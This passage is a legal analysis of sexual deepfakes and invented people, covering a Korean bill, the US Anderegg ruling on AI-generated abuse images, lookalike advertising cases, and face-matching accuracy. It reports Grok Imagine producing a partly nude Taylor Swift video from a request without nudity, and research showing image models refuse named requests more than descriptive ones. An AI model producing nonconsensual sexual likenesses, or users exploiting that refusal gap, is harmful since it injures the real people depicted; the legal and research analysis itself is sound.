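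For now, the main charge available for a sexual image of an invented adult is distributing obscene material under the Information and Communications Network Act. That law does not require a real victim, so an alternative charge under it might have led to a conviction in Goyang. Kyunghyang Shinmun gives its maximum penalty as one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, compared with seven years or 50 million won for distributing a deepfake under the sexual-violence statute. The Network Act also does not punish possession alone, while the sexual-violence statute allows up to three years in prison for possessing a deepfake of a real person.

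The difference gives a defendant a good reason to say the woman is invented. Choi Ran, deputy director of the Korea Sexual Violence Relief Center, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that people who make deepfakes often say this to exploit the gap in the law. Choi also argued that most virtual people come from software that has learned from and combined real women's bodies and faces, so legislators should consider the discriminatory harm to women, not just whether a particular woman exists.

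The National Court Administration, which runs the courts under the Supreme Court, has advised the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to be cautious. It said the sexual-violence statute exists to protect sexual self-determination, meaning a person's right to decide about their own sexual life. An invented person has no such right, so an offence without a real victim may not belong in that statute. The Administration suggested that legislators could consider heavier penalties under the Network Act instead. Kim Young-mi, a lawyer, took a similar view in Kyunghyang Shinmun but accepted that some offenders use invented people to get around the law.

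Another lawyer, Cho Yoon-hee, objects that punishing every depiction of a wholly invented person under the sexual-violence statute could restrict lawful expression, and wants legislators to define the offence more precisely. The bill covers only depictions of people who could be mistaken for real ones. This excludes obvious cartoons, but it excludes much less when ordinary software can produce photorealistic images. A man who watched a realistic film of invented adults could face up to three years in prison, even if nobody had used a real person's picture and he had shown the film to no one.

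Choi's first argument answers part of this, because a rule that requires proof of a real victim benefits people who hide how they made an image. But that argument supports a response to doubtful cases, and the bill would also cover cases in which everyone agrees that the person is invented. The argument about training would justify the wider rule only if using someone's photograph to train a generator is the same kind of wrong as depicting them. The women in the training photographs are real, but a viewer of the finished image usually won't recognise any of them. Heavier penalties under the Network Act would deal with distribution in both kinds of case without anyone having to decide whether the woman exists. They would not apply to a man who keeps the images to himself, and if a man distributed images of a real woman whom investigators never found, he would be convicted of obscenity without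 any finding that he had wronged her.

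## Wholly invented people: United States v. Anderegg

The United States already has an offence similar to the South Korean proposal, but it covers only sexual images of children. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, enacted in 2003, applies to obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist. On 25 August 2026, in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not use its possession provision against a man who kept images of invented children at home.

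The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of online child exploitation. The user had sent sexual images to a minor. The images looked computer-generated, and he had explained that he made them by typing descriptions into Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending such images to a child under 16. In the Justice Department's May 2024 announcement of the charges, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM [child sexual abuse material] generated by AI is still CSAM".

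The district judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025 and left the other three in place. The government appealed before any trial, so the appeal judges assumed its allegations were true.

### What the government conceded

At the appeal hearing, the government conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one. The second point does not prove the first, because investigators may fail to link an image to a child who does exist. In Goyang, the judges knew only that nobody had linked the pictures to a real woman. Because the prosecutors in Anderegg conceded both points, the Seventh Circuit did not have to decide how to prove whether a child was real or invented.

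The prosecutors had little reason to argue over whether the children were real. Section 1466A made the children's existence irrelevant to the charges, and the prosecutors' own evidence suggested that the children were invented. The messages about Stable Diffusion help to prove that Anderegg produced the images, but they also suggest that he started from text prompts rather than a photograph. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, an analysis of the district judge's ruling, describes the case as unusual because most of the other federal AI prosecutions its author had seen involved altered images of real children.

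### Why possession at home is different

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech but not obscenity. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The government can punish people who sell or distribute obscene material. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with a man convicted of keeping three reels of obscene film in his house. It held that the government cannot punish someone merely for keeping such material "in the privacy of his own home".

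A different rule applies to sexual images of real children. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban their sale even when they are not obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this rule to possession at home. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market that exploited them, not to control Osborne's mind as Georgia had tried to control Stanley's.

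In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show a minor. The ban covered computer-made images and films with young-looking adult actors, even if they were not obscene. The Court held that this material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so the reasons behind *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply.

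Anderegg's case fell between these precedents. The government alleged that his images were obscene, which the 1996 law had not required, but unlike the images in *Osborne*, they showed no real child. Judge John Z. Lee, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, held that *Stanley* protected the images unless the government had a compelling reason to override that protection.

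The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines and because *Stanley* concerned only obscenity involving adults. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the *Stanley* decision had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

The government then offered four reasons to override the right. It argued that offenders might use the images to groom children, that viewing the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that allowing them would make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four reasons in 2002 but left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between invented images and abuse. Lee found that the government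 had only repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

The government's best reply was that section 1466A covers only obscene images, while the 1996 law could also have covered serious films. This difference matters because the Supreme Court had objected in 2002 to banning lawful speech, and distributing obscenity is generally illegal. But under *Stanley*, a person's right to keep something at home does not depend on whether it would be lawful to sell, so the difference helps the government less than it first seems.

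### What the ruling leaves punishable

The ruling concerns only the possession charge, and only as applied to the facts alleged against Anderegg. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor still stand. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and courts elsewhere may disagree.

*Anderegg*'s practical effect is therefore rather small. Someone who generates an obscene image of an invented child at home may keep it, but prosecutors can still charge him with producing it. Someone who downloads such an image may face a charge of receiving it, because the Supreme Court has held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have others supply it. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), for example, a jury had convicted the defendant under section 1466A of receiving drawn images. *Anderegg* most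 benefits a defendant when prosecutors can find his images but cannot prove that he made or received them.

### When real and invented images look the same

The government's fourth reason dates from the 1990s, when Congress feared that defendants with photographs of real children would claim the pictures were computer-made, and that experts would be unable to tell. Congress therefore banned both kinds. The Supreme Court answered that this "turns the First Amendment upside down", because the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. The Court would rather let some guilty people escape than punish people for lawful images.

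The Court was also sceptical of the related market argument. It reasoned that if invented images were indistinguishable from real ones, they would drive the real ones out of the market, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer could supply the same picture. This reasoning assumes that buyers do not care whether the child is real and that producers abuse children mainly for money.

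Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in 2002 but thought the problem of proof was the government's most persuasive argument. But the government could not name any defendant acquitted because the images might be computer-made. Thomas wrote that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that images showed real children, and that Congress should then be free to regulate some invented images narrowly. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor raised similar concerns.

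In *Anderegg*, Lee added a separate opinion, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined but Judge Doris Pryor did not. In it, Lee asked the Supreme Court for further guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee wrote that the day Thomas had predicted may have arrived, citing experts who say generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs of abuse. Investigators may waste time looking for children who do not exist, and offenders may disguise pictures of real victims to look generated. Lee also mentioned claims, which the government had not raised, that developers trained image generators on abuse images.

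Investigators have far more material to sort. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. But those reports include altered images and attempts to obtain images, so they do not show how many of the children were invented.

Thomas's condition was that prosecutors could no longer prove their cases. The two judges cite evidence of strain on investigators but no acquittal. *Anderegg* could not have been an example of such an acquittal, because everyone agreed that the children were invented. Lee acknowledged that the record was too limited to settle these questions. A better test would be a prosecution in which the government believed that a child was real but lost because it could not prove it.

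### Who has to prove that the child is real

When an offence requires a real child, the prosecution normally has to prove that there was one. The government told the Supreme Court in 2002 that the 1996 law merely moved this burden to the accused. It relied on the law's affirmative defence, which let a person charged with distributing images avoid conviction by proving that the makers had used only adults.

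The Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in putting this burden on the defendant. A person who did not make a picture may be unable to establish who the actors were, or even that they existed. The Court reasoned that if the government finds the question hard, an innocent possessor will find it at least as hard. It did not decide whether such a burden could ever be lawful, because this defence was too narrow anyway. It was not available to people charged with possession or to people who had made their images entirely by computer.

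Congress tried again in 2003. One category of child pornography in the U.S. Code now covers computer images that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude the child was real. A U.S. Senate (2003) report on the bill described an "absolute" affirmative defence for any image made without using an actual child. Congress thus accepted a viewer's impression in place of proof that a child existed, which the Tokyo judges had refused to do, but it allowed defendants to prove otherwise.

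This wider defence resolves the complaint that the old one was incomplete, but some defendants may still be unable to use it. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that a defendant who could not meet the burden of proof might be punished for an image that "might or might not have been produced with an actual minor". It read the 2002 decision as suggesting that an affirmative defence would be unconstitutional unless every class of defendant could effectively use it.

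Image generators make the unevenness worse. A man who generated a picture may have the software and a record of what he typed, while a man who downloaded the same picture may have only the file. The defence would then be easier for the maker to prove. *Anderegg* did not test this, because section 1466A applies whether or not the child exists, which makes the defence irrelevant.

Defendants do not win merely by pointing out that an image could be artificial. In February 2026, a Connecticut appeals court upheld the convictions of a man who argued that the state had not proved the children were real (Daley, 2026, *Court Upholds Child Porn Conviction, Says Kids Were Real*). He had admitted to a detective that he had child pornography on his computer. Such admissions may become more valuable to prosecutors as it gets harder to tell from an image whether a child is real.

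### Altered images of an identifiable minor

Federal law treats an image differently if somebody made or altered it to show an "identifiable minor" in sexual conduct. The definition in 18 U.S.C. 2256(9) requires that the person was under 18 when the image was made or altered, or that the maker used a picture of them as a minor. The person must also be "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic.

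Under the definition, prosecutors also do not have to prove the person's actual identity, so a source image could be enough even if nobody knows the child's name, as in the Tokyo case.

The definition still requires proof that the person exists. A generated face may look like an actual person in that it looks convincingly human, but the definition covers only "a person" who was a minor or whose picture the maker used, which excludes an invented child. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it does not specify who must be able to recognise the person.

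The Supreme Court mentioned altered photographs in *Free Speech Coalition* but did not rule on them, because nobody had challenged that part of the law. It said that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the material in *Ferber*. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit followed this reasoning in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), upholding the conviction of a man who had joined real girls' faces to the bodies of adult women. It held that the First Amendment did not protect the images, because the girls' interests were at stake even though none of them had taken part in sexual conduct. According to a paper from the North Dakota Legislature, courts have consistently applied federal law to altered images of identifiable minors.

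In the American cases, as in Nagoya, using a recognisable child's face is enough to create a victim. If Anderegg had worked from a photograph of a real child, he could not have relied on the concession that decided his appeal. Some people have misunderstood this. PetaPixel's *Photographer Stops Posting Kids' Photos* (2026) describes a Texas photographer who removed pictures of children from her pages after the ruling because she feared that somebody would alter them. The danger is real, but the ruling does not protect anyone who alters such pictures.

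### Reactions and the Supreme Court

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) called the decision a "big defense win". Civil-liberties groups had defended the underlying rule long before. When the Supreme Court announced it in 2002, Ann Beeson of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the Court for separating protected speech from material that harms actual children (ACLU, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*).

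Evan Lenow, president of the Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, wants that distinction removed. In Pathway's *Ruling gives AI-generated child porn a constitutional loophole* (2026), he argues that it should not matter whether an image shows a real person, because the people who make and view such images intend to believe they are real. This argument rests on what happens in the viewer's mind, which *Stanley* rules out as a ground for banning private possession. Lenow also argues that the technology leads to mass exploitation of children. The Supreme Court said it would consider that kind of argument, but it needs evidence that the government did not provide in *Anderegg*.

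Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the law reviewed. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the judges of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at this scale, and that their reasoning at least deserves reconsideration. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the Supreme Court to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law applies to generative AI.

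The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted that *Anderegg* would reach the Supreme Court. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had petitioned. The usual 90-day deadline passed on 23 November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing in the Seventh Circuit would also have delayed it.

Seaton's lawyers had already asked the Court to consider section 1466A. In March, Hall and Carpenter (2026) argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the First Amendment protects cartoons that show no real or real-looking child. They expressly distinguished the drawings in the case from AI images and deepfakes, so they did not ask the Court what to do when a viewer cannot tell whether the child exists.

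## Celebrity resemblance and lookalikes

When a sexual image resembles a celebrity, the question is whether it shows her or someone who looks like her, since she is known to exist and photographs of her are easy to find. American judges faced this problem in the 1980s because advertisers who could not get a famous person sometimes hired a lookalike.

### The guest at the Dior wedding

In autumn 1983, Christian Dior's New York company ran a magazine advertisement showing a fictional wedding. One guest looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, the former First Lady, who never let companies use her name or picture to sell things. The guest was Barbara Reynolds, a secretary hired through an agency called Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes. Onassis sued under a New York law against using a living person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent.

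The case, *Onassis v. Christian Dior*, depended on the meaning of "portrait or picture", since the advertisement did not name Onassis and the photograph was of Reynolds. In *Jackie's Suit Against Christian Dior*, Judge Edward Greenfield (1984) held that it was still Onassis's picture. He reasoned that a photograph may depict only the person in front of the lens, but a portrait can be any representation that conveys someone's likeness. He relied on *Binns v. Vitagraph*, a 1913 case about a film company that had hired an actor to play Binns, a ship's wireless operator. New York's highest court had held that the film used Binns's picture because the company meant to represent him and succeeded.

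The Dior advertisers also meant to represent a particular person, Onassis. They knew she would refuse, so they asked the agency for a woman who could pass for her. They put Reynolds, an unknown secretary, among three real celebrities and called the wedding "legendary", a description her own presence would not have justified. Greenfield thought that if he allowed this, any company a celebrity turned down could hire a double.

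Greenfield judged the overall impression, so small differences between the two women's faces did not matter, but he expected viewers to be able to recognise the famous person. The advertisement also included a man resembling Charles de Gaulle, and Greenfield remarked that nobody would readily recognise him because only part of his nose and chin was visible.

The order barred Reynolds from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements, but she could still use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays.

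### Woody Allen and the video shop

The same agency supplied Phil Boroff, a Woody Allen lookalike, for a 1984 advertisement by National Video, a chain of rental shops. In the advertisement, Boroff leaned on a shop counter beside cassettes of two of Allen's films, while the shop assistant seemed to gasp at meeting a celebrity.

Chief Judge Constance Baker Motley found *Allen v. National Video, Inc* (1985) harder than the Dior case. She reasoned that a drawing exists only to represent something, so it is a portrait of whoever viewers recognise in it. But Boroff, the lookalike, was a person with a right to his own face. She therefore asked whether most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would be likely to think that the photograph of Boroff was also of Allen.

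Motley was not sure they would. Boroff had a wider face and larger eyebrows than Allen, and his hairstyle was like Allen's in earlier films. The defendants also said that the man was a devoted fan whom the assistant had mistaken for Allen. Motley doubted this but thought a reasonable jury might accept it, so she left the question undecided.

Allen won anyway under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that prohibits misleading advertising. He had to show that customers were likely to be confused about his involvement with National Video, but not that anyone had actually been confused. Motley held that confusion was likely even if some customers realised the man was not Allen, because such a deliberate reference could suggest that he had approved of it. One version of the advertisement stated in tiny print that an agency had provided a celebrity double, but few readers would notice this, and it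 left open whether Allen endorsed the shops.

In *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc.* (1988), a second case about the same double, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York again ruled for Allen under the Lanham Act without deciding the claim about his picture.

### Why the advertising cases do not settle sexual-image cases

A court trying a sexual deepfake offence has to decide whether the picture is of the famous person, a question that Motley avoided. The Lanham Act test is little help, because a sexual deepfake can harm a singer even if nobody thinks she endorsed a product.

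That test also treats identity too loosely. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Vanna White of the television show *Wheel of Fortune* was able to pursue claims for false endorsement and the use of her identity over a robot. It wore a blonde wig, a red dress and pearls, and stood in front of the show's game board. Everyone could see that the robot stood for White, but it did not have her face or body. An image like that could hardly meet the TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirement that it be indistinguishable from an authentic picture of her.

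Greenfield's test is closer to what a criminal court needs, but the New York statute he applied covers only advertising and trade. Within those limits, the statute covers some pictures that a law on realistic forgeries would miss. One of his precedents was *Ali v. Playgirl* (1978), where a magazine had printed a drawing of a naked boxer with Muhammad Ali's recognisable features, and the court held that it counted as a picture of Ali. The same drawing would probably not be a digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though it clearly showed Ali, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

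Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet says in the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* that American law handles images that deceive people much better than images that most viewers know are manipulated. She thinks the law is somewhat stronger on nudes, at least against the person who spreads them.

Intent was also easier to prove in the advertising cases. Both judges ruled on undisputed facts, including the deliberate hiring of a lookalike. Someone accused over a generated image can deny having any celebrity in mind, and the prosecution may then have to prove otherwise.

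Motley's distinction between a drawing and an actor is still useful. A generated figure is more like the drawing, because it isn't a person who earns a living with their own face. But a generator can produce a face that nobody meant to represent anyone, and then recognition alone is weaker evidence than in her example. Greenfield's emphasis on *purposeful* resemblance fits generated images better, as does his attention to the caption, the setting and how the advertisers chose the face.

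### Grok Imagine and Taylor Swift

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that makes pictures from typed requests and turns them into short videos. Jess Weatherbed tested it for The Verge and reported the result in *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for a picture of Swift, by name, celebrating at a music festival, and did not ask for nudity. The tool returned more than 30 pictures. Weatherbed turned one of them into a video using a preset labelled "spicy", and the video showed Swift partly nude.

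Weatherbed chose a preset that suggested sexual content, but according to Firstpost, she stressed that this was all she did. When she explicitly asked for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, the tool produced blank squares. Some of the other videos she made with the preset were suggestive but contained no nudity.

Later headlines blurred the difference between asking for Swift and asking for nudity. Hawkinson (2025) correctly reported in The Independent that the request had not mentioned nudity, but someone who read only the headline, *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*, might think that nobody had asked for Swift.

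There is little doubt about whom the video depicted, because the request named her and The Verge found the likeness imperfect but recognisable. Weatherbed's request did not mention nudity, which matters to who was responsible for the sexual content but not to whom the video depicted. The imperfect likeness could matter more. Most of the pictures looked slightly unnatural, and a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would not find such a video indistinguishable from a real one. xAI, the tool's maker, already banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, so the video violated its policy.

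### A request that names the celebrity

A name in the request is usually the best evidence of what the maker intended. The caption may name someone else or no one, but a name there is evidence of whom viewers will think the image shows.

Putting a person's name in a prompt doesn't guarantee a likeness. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 public figures, from world-famous to obscure, and generated four pictures for each name. It compared the pictures with a real photograph using face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from faces so that software can measure how similar two faces are. More famous people tended to get closer likenesses, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect relationship). When a name was unfamiliar, the models often made up a plausible face based on the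 background the name suggested.

The researchers also made a slightly altered, fictitious version of each name. For the least famous tenth of the real names, their test was roughly no better than guessing which name was real. The test relies partly on whether repeated requests for a name produce the same face or different ones, since the same face tends to recur when the model has learned it. An investigator with access to the generator could repeat a suspect's request to see whether the name reliably produces that person.

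If a man prompts an image generator with a little-known actress's name and gets an invented face, the picture does not depict her, even if he meant it to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would probably not apply, even if the picture were captioned with her name, because a caption cannot make the face indistinguishable from hers. In New South Wales, a caption that passes the picture off as genuine could still be enough. That seems sensible, because people who have never seen the actress may believe the caption.

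### A description without a name

A description can identify someone as surely as a name. If it mentions an award or role that only one actress has had, the maker can hardly claim that he had nobody in mind. A description of hair colour, age and build fits thousands of women, so linking it to one of them takes other evidence, such as a message telling a friend who the picture was meant to show.

In an early test, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote roughly 300 descriptions, each meant to fit one celebrity without naming them. They gave these to six image models and used face-matching software to compare the generated images with five real photographs of each person. Depending on the model, the images matched in 33% to 80% of cases for actors and 18% to 72% for singers. The models did better with more famous people. All six models are now old. The descriptions could also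 mention a person's career as well as their looks, which probably helped the models produce a match.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a larger test at Sony AI in March 2026, reported in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They gave 14 image models 1,809 requests based on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. When the request described the subject's appearance without naming it, an average of 27% to 28% of attempts produced something recognisable. That average covers all three categories, and celebrities had by far the lowest rate overall, so the figure for unnamed celebrities is probably lower.

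Even these numbers are rough. A vision-language model, software that answers questions about pictures, decided whether each image contained anyone or anything recognisable. It was right about only 67.7% of a separate set of images labelled by people, and it tended to report famous subjects too often. An image also counted if the model identified a different celebrity from the one in the description.

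Most of the models refused requests that named a person much more often than requests that did not. This gives a user who wants a picture of a particular singer a reason to leave out her name, so a prompt that doesn't name her is weak evidence that the user did not mean her.

### A celebrity whom nobody asked for

A user may ask for an invented adult, describe nobody in particular, and get a face that viewers take for a film star's. The resemblance is then the only evidence that the image depicts the star, and the request is evidence that it doesn't. Neither Yang nor Hoag and their colleagues measured how often this happens, because all their descriptions started from a known subject.

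A real person can appear in a generated image without being requested. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that an old version of Stable Diffusion reproduced pictures of real people from prompts that apparently named nobody, including ordinary phrases about clothing. The researchers found the original pictures on shopping sites and could identify one of the people by name. A user who saw one of these images could easily believe that the software had invented the person.

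A man who generates a picture that happens to resemble a stranger can credibly say he had never heard of her. That claim is rarely credible when the picture resembles a film star, though he may not know a singer who is famous in Seoul. If he posts the picture with a joke about the star's latest film, he shows that he noticed the resemblance.

How he chose the picture also matters. A generator may offer dozens of faces for one request, as it did for Weatherbed. The first resemblance may have been accidental, but if he keeps that picture and asks for more like it, he is deliberately seeking the star's likeness. This is similar to what the Dior advertisers did when they asked an agency for a double.

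If he denies having noticed, the case depends heavily on viewers, and it matters how they are questioned. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT make new pictures of 100 celebrities from photographs, without giving it their names. They then asked 115 people to tell real pictures from generated ones. The viewers were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Knowing a celebrity's face well did not help them spot the generated pictures. In a further experiment, showing two real photographs beside each picture raised accuracy only to 58%.

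These results suggest that a generated picture of a celebrity can easily pass as authentic. But the researchers put the celebrity's name above every picture, so the results don't show that viewers would have recognized the celebrity unprompted. Asking "Is this a real photo of her?" prompts people to look for a resemblance. A court deciding whether a picture identifies the star would do better to ask people whom they see, and to accept "nobody" as an answer.

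### A performer who looks like someone famous

If an adult performer who naturally resembles a celebrity agrees to appear in a sexual film under her own name, the film depicts the performer. She has the same right to her own face that Motley recognised for Boroff, and the celebrity cannot withhold consent on her behalf. An unedited film of her is also not a digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since nobody used software to create a false picture of anyone.

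A producer might, however, present the film as depicting the celebrity by styling the performer's hair like the celebrity's, copying a famous set and putting the celebrity's name in the title. Greenfield would have counted all of this as evidence of whom the film was meant to represent. The film would still be a camera recording rather than a digital forgery, so the celebrity would probably need another kind of claim, such as defamation or misuse of her identity. The English creation offence might be wider. A film staged to pass as a recording of the celebrity could arguably meet its definition, although Parliament was clearly thinking of deepfakes.

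A parody that names the celebrity but makes the performance obvious is different, because viewers understand that they are watching somebody else. A disclaimer can help if people are likely to see it. The word "lookalike" in small print on a title page would do little once the clip circulates without that page. Showing the performer's own name at the start identifies her to viewers.

Generators make this case harder, because the performer may license her photographs to a company that makes new sexual images of her. These images could resemble the celebrity as much as the performer does, and face-matching software might report a false match between the two women. Blocking every image that resembles a celebrity would prevent the performer from using her own likeness. But someone with a deepfake of the celebrity could claim that it shows a consenting lookalike. To tell these cases apart, somebody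 would have to check whether the performer exists, whether she agreed to this use, and whether the images came from her photographs.

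## What face matching can establish

Face-matching software measures how alike two faces are. It is very accurate with good photographs, where a close resemblance suggests that both show the same person. A close resemblance is weaker evidence that a generated sexual image depicts a real person, because a generated face may resemble someone who had nothing to do with the picture.

### How a face becomes a match

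Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, describes the steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). The program first finds the face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on a great many people, with many photographs of each, until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

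The program then calculates a score from the two embeddings. Companies keep their exact methods secret, but a common one is cosine similarity:

score = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a₁ is the first number in one list, b₁ is the first number in the other, and |a| and |b| measure how large the numbers in each list are overall. The score is 1 if the lists follow exactly the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

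Finally, the operator chooses a threshold, and the program reports a match when the score reaches it. A lower threshold produces more false matches, in which the program treats two people as one, while a higher threshold makes it miss more pairs that show the same person.

Each developer scores similarity on a different scale, and the scores are not probabilities. Grother gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave them 0.41, a strong match on its scale, where fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. Another company's algorithm from 2014 gave them 0.56 and failed to match them. A court therefore learns almost nothing from an expert who says that two faces are "0.56 similar", unless it also hears how often that version of the software gives two different people a score that high.

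### Comparing two faces and searching a gallery

A one-to-one comparison requires a candidate, such as a woman who says the image shows her or a person in a photograph found on the suspect's phone. The software can then compare the candidate's face with the face in the generated image. When there is no candidate, an investigator can search a gallery, which is a set of known faces.

Each entry in a gallery of "known" faces pairs an embedding with whatever information came with the photograph. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a gallery in which one entry is a man's LinkedIn picture and another is an unknown person seen in London on a particular day. A hit may therefore lead only to another photograph of an unnamed person. If that photograph is genuine, it could still help a prosecutor who has to prove that the person exists but not who she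 is, as in the Tokyo case.

Some operators have the program return only the faces that reach a threshold score, which may be none. Police investigators often have it return a fixed number of the closest faces, however low their scores, and then examine them. This second kind of search returns candidates even for an invented face, so getting a candidate is no evidence that the person depicted is real. Operators can also lower a threshold after seeing the result. In Grother's example from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, a search returns nothing at a threshold of 45 but two leads at 42.

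NIST regularly publishes results from its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In March 2026 its one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed about 1.1% of true pairs at a threshold that produced one false match per million comparisons. For searches across many faces, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of enrolled people while wrongly matching someone in one search in a thousand.

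Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using pictures of himself taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in shadow and one in full profile. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score.

According to Grother, a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, the search picture has few quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. A sexual deepfake is manipulated by definition, and investigators usually don't know whether the person it depicts is in the gallery.

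### What a hit is worth

Suppose that a gallery holds 1 million people and that the chance of a false match is 1 in a million for each comparison. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for the chance that a search for someone outside the gallery wrongly matches at least one person in it:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the chance of a false match in one comparison is about one in a million, and an invented face is compared with a gallery of a million people, the chance of no false match is about 37%. The face therefore has about a 63% chance of matching someone.

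Suppose an investigator searches for the faces in 1,000 images, of which 100 show an enrolled person and 900 show invented faces. The search finds 95 of the 100, but the invented faces produce about 569 false hits, so only about 14% of the hits are right. A threshold that looked extremely strict for one comparison is far too loose for this search. The table shows results at stricter thresholds, on the generous assumption that the search still finds all 95.

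| Chance of a false match per comparison | Chance that an invented face matches someone | False hits from 900 invented faces | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 569 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 86 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.9 | 99% |

The last row is realistic, since it has the same rate of false alarms per search as the NEC result. But it is difficult to keep misses low at that threshold when the search pictures are deepfakes rather than border or police photographs.

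The share of hits that are correct also depends on how many of the images show someone in the gallery. If only 10 of the 1,000 do, and the search finds 95% of them, about 1.5% of the hits are correct at the loosest threshold and 91% at the strictest. An investigator who does not know this proportion cannot say how likely a hit is to be correct, even if they know exactly how accurate the software is.

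The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not quite. Some faces are more ordinary than others and match more people. False matches are therefore concentrated on those faces, so fewer than 63% of invented faces would match somebody, but some would match several people. NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Some adjust their scores to keep the rate of false alarms about the same as the gallery grows, and their performance can only be measured by testing them on the actual gallery.

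### Differences between groups

Grother cites NIST's 2019 finding that false matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, with large variations between algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches arise mainly because the faces are similar, so they occur even in pristine images. It adds that having too few pictures of a group in the training data can make an algorithm worse at telling that group's members apart.

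False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In one of NIST's examples, searches for women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. Elsewhere in the same table, the rates were no more than three times those for European women.

Part of the gap arises because a group with more people in the gallery has more chances of a false match. NIST's gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, but a ratio of just over three to one is far too small to explain a 200-fold difference. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so group size cannot explain their higher rate.

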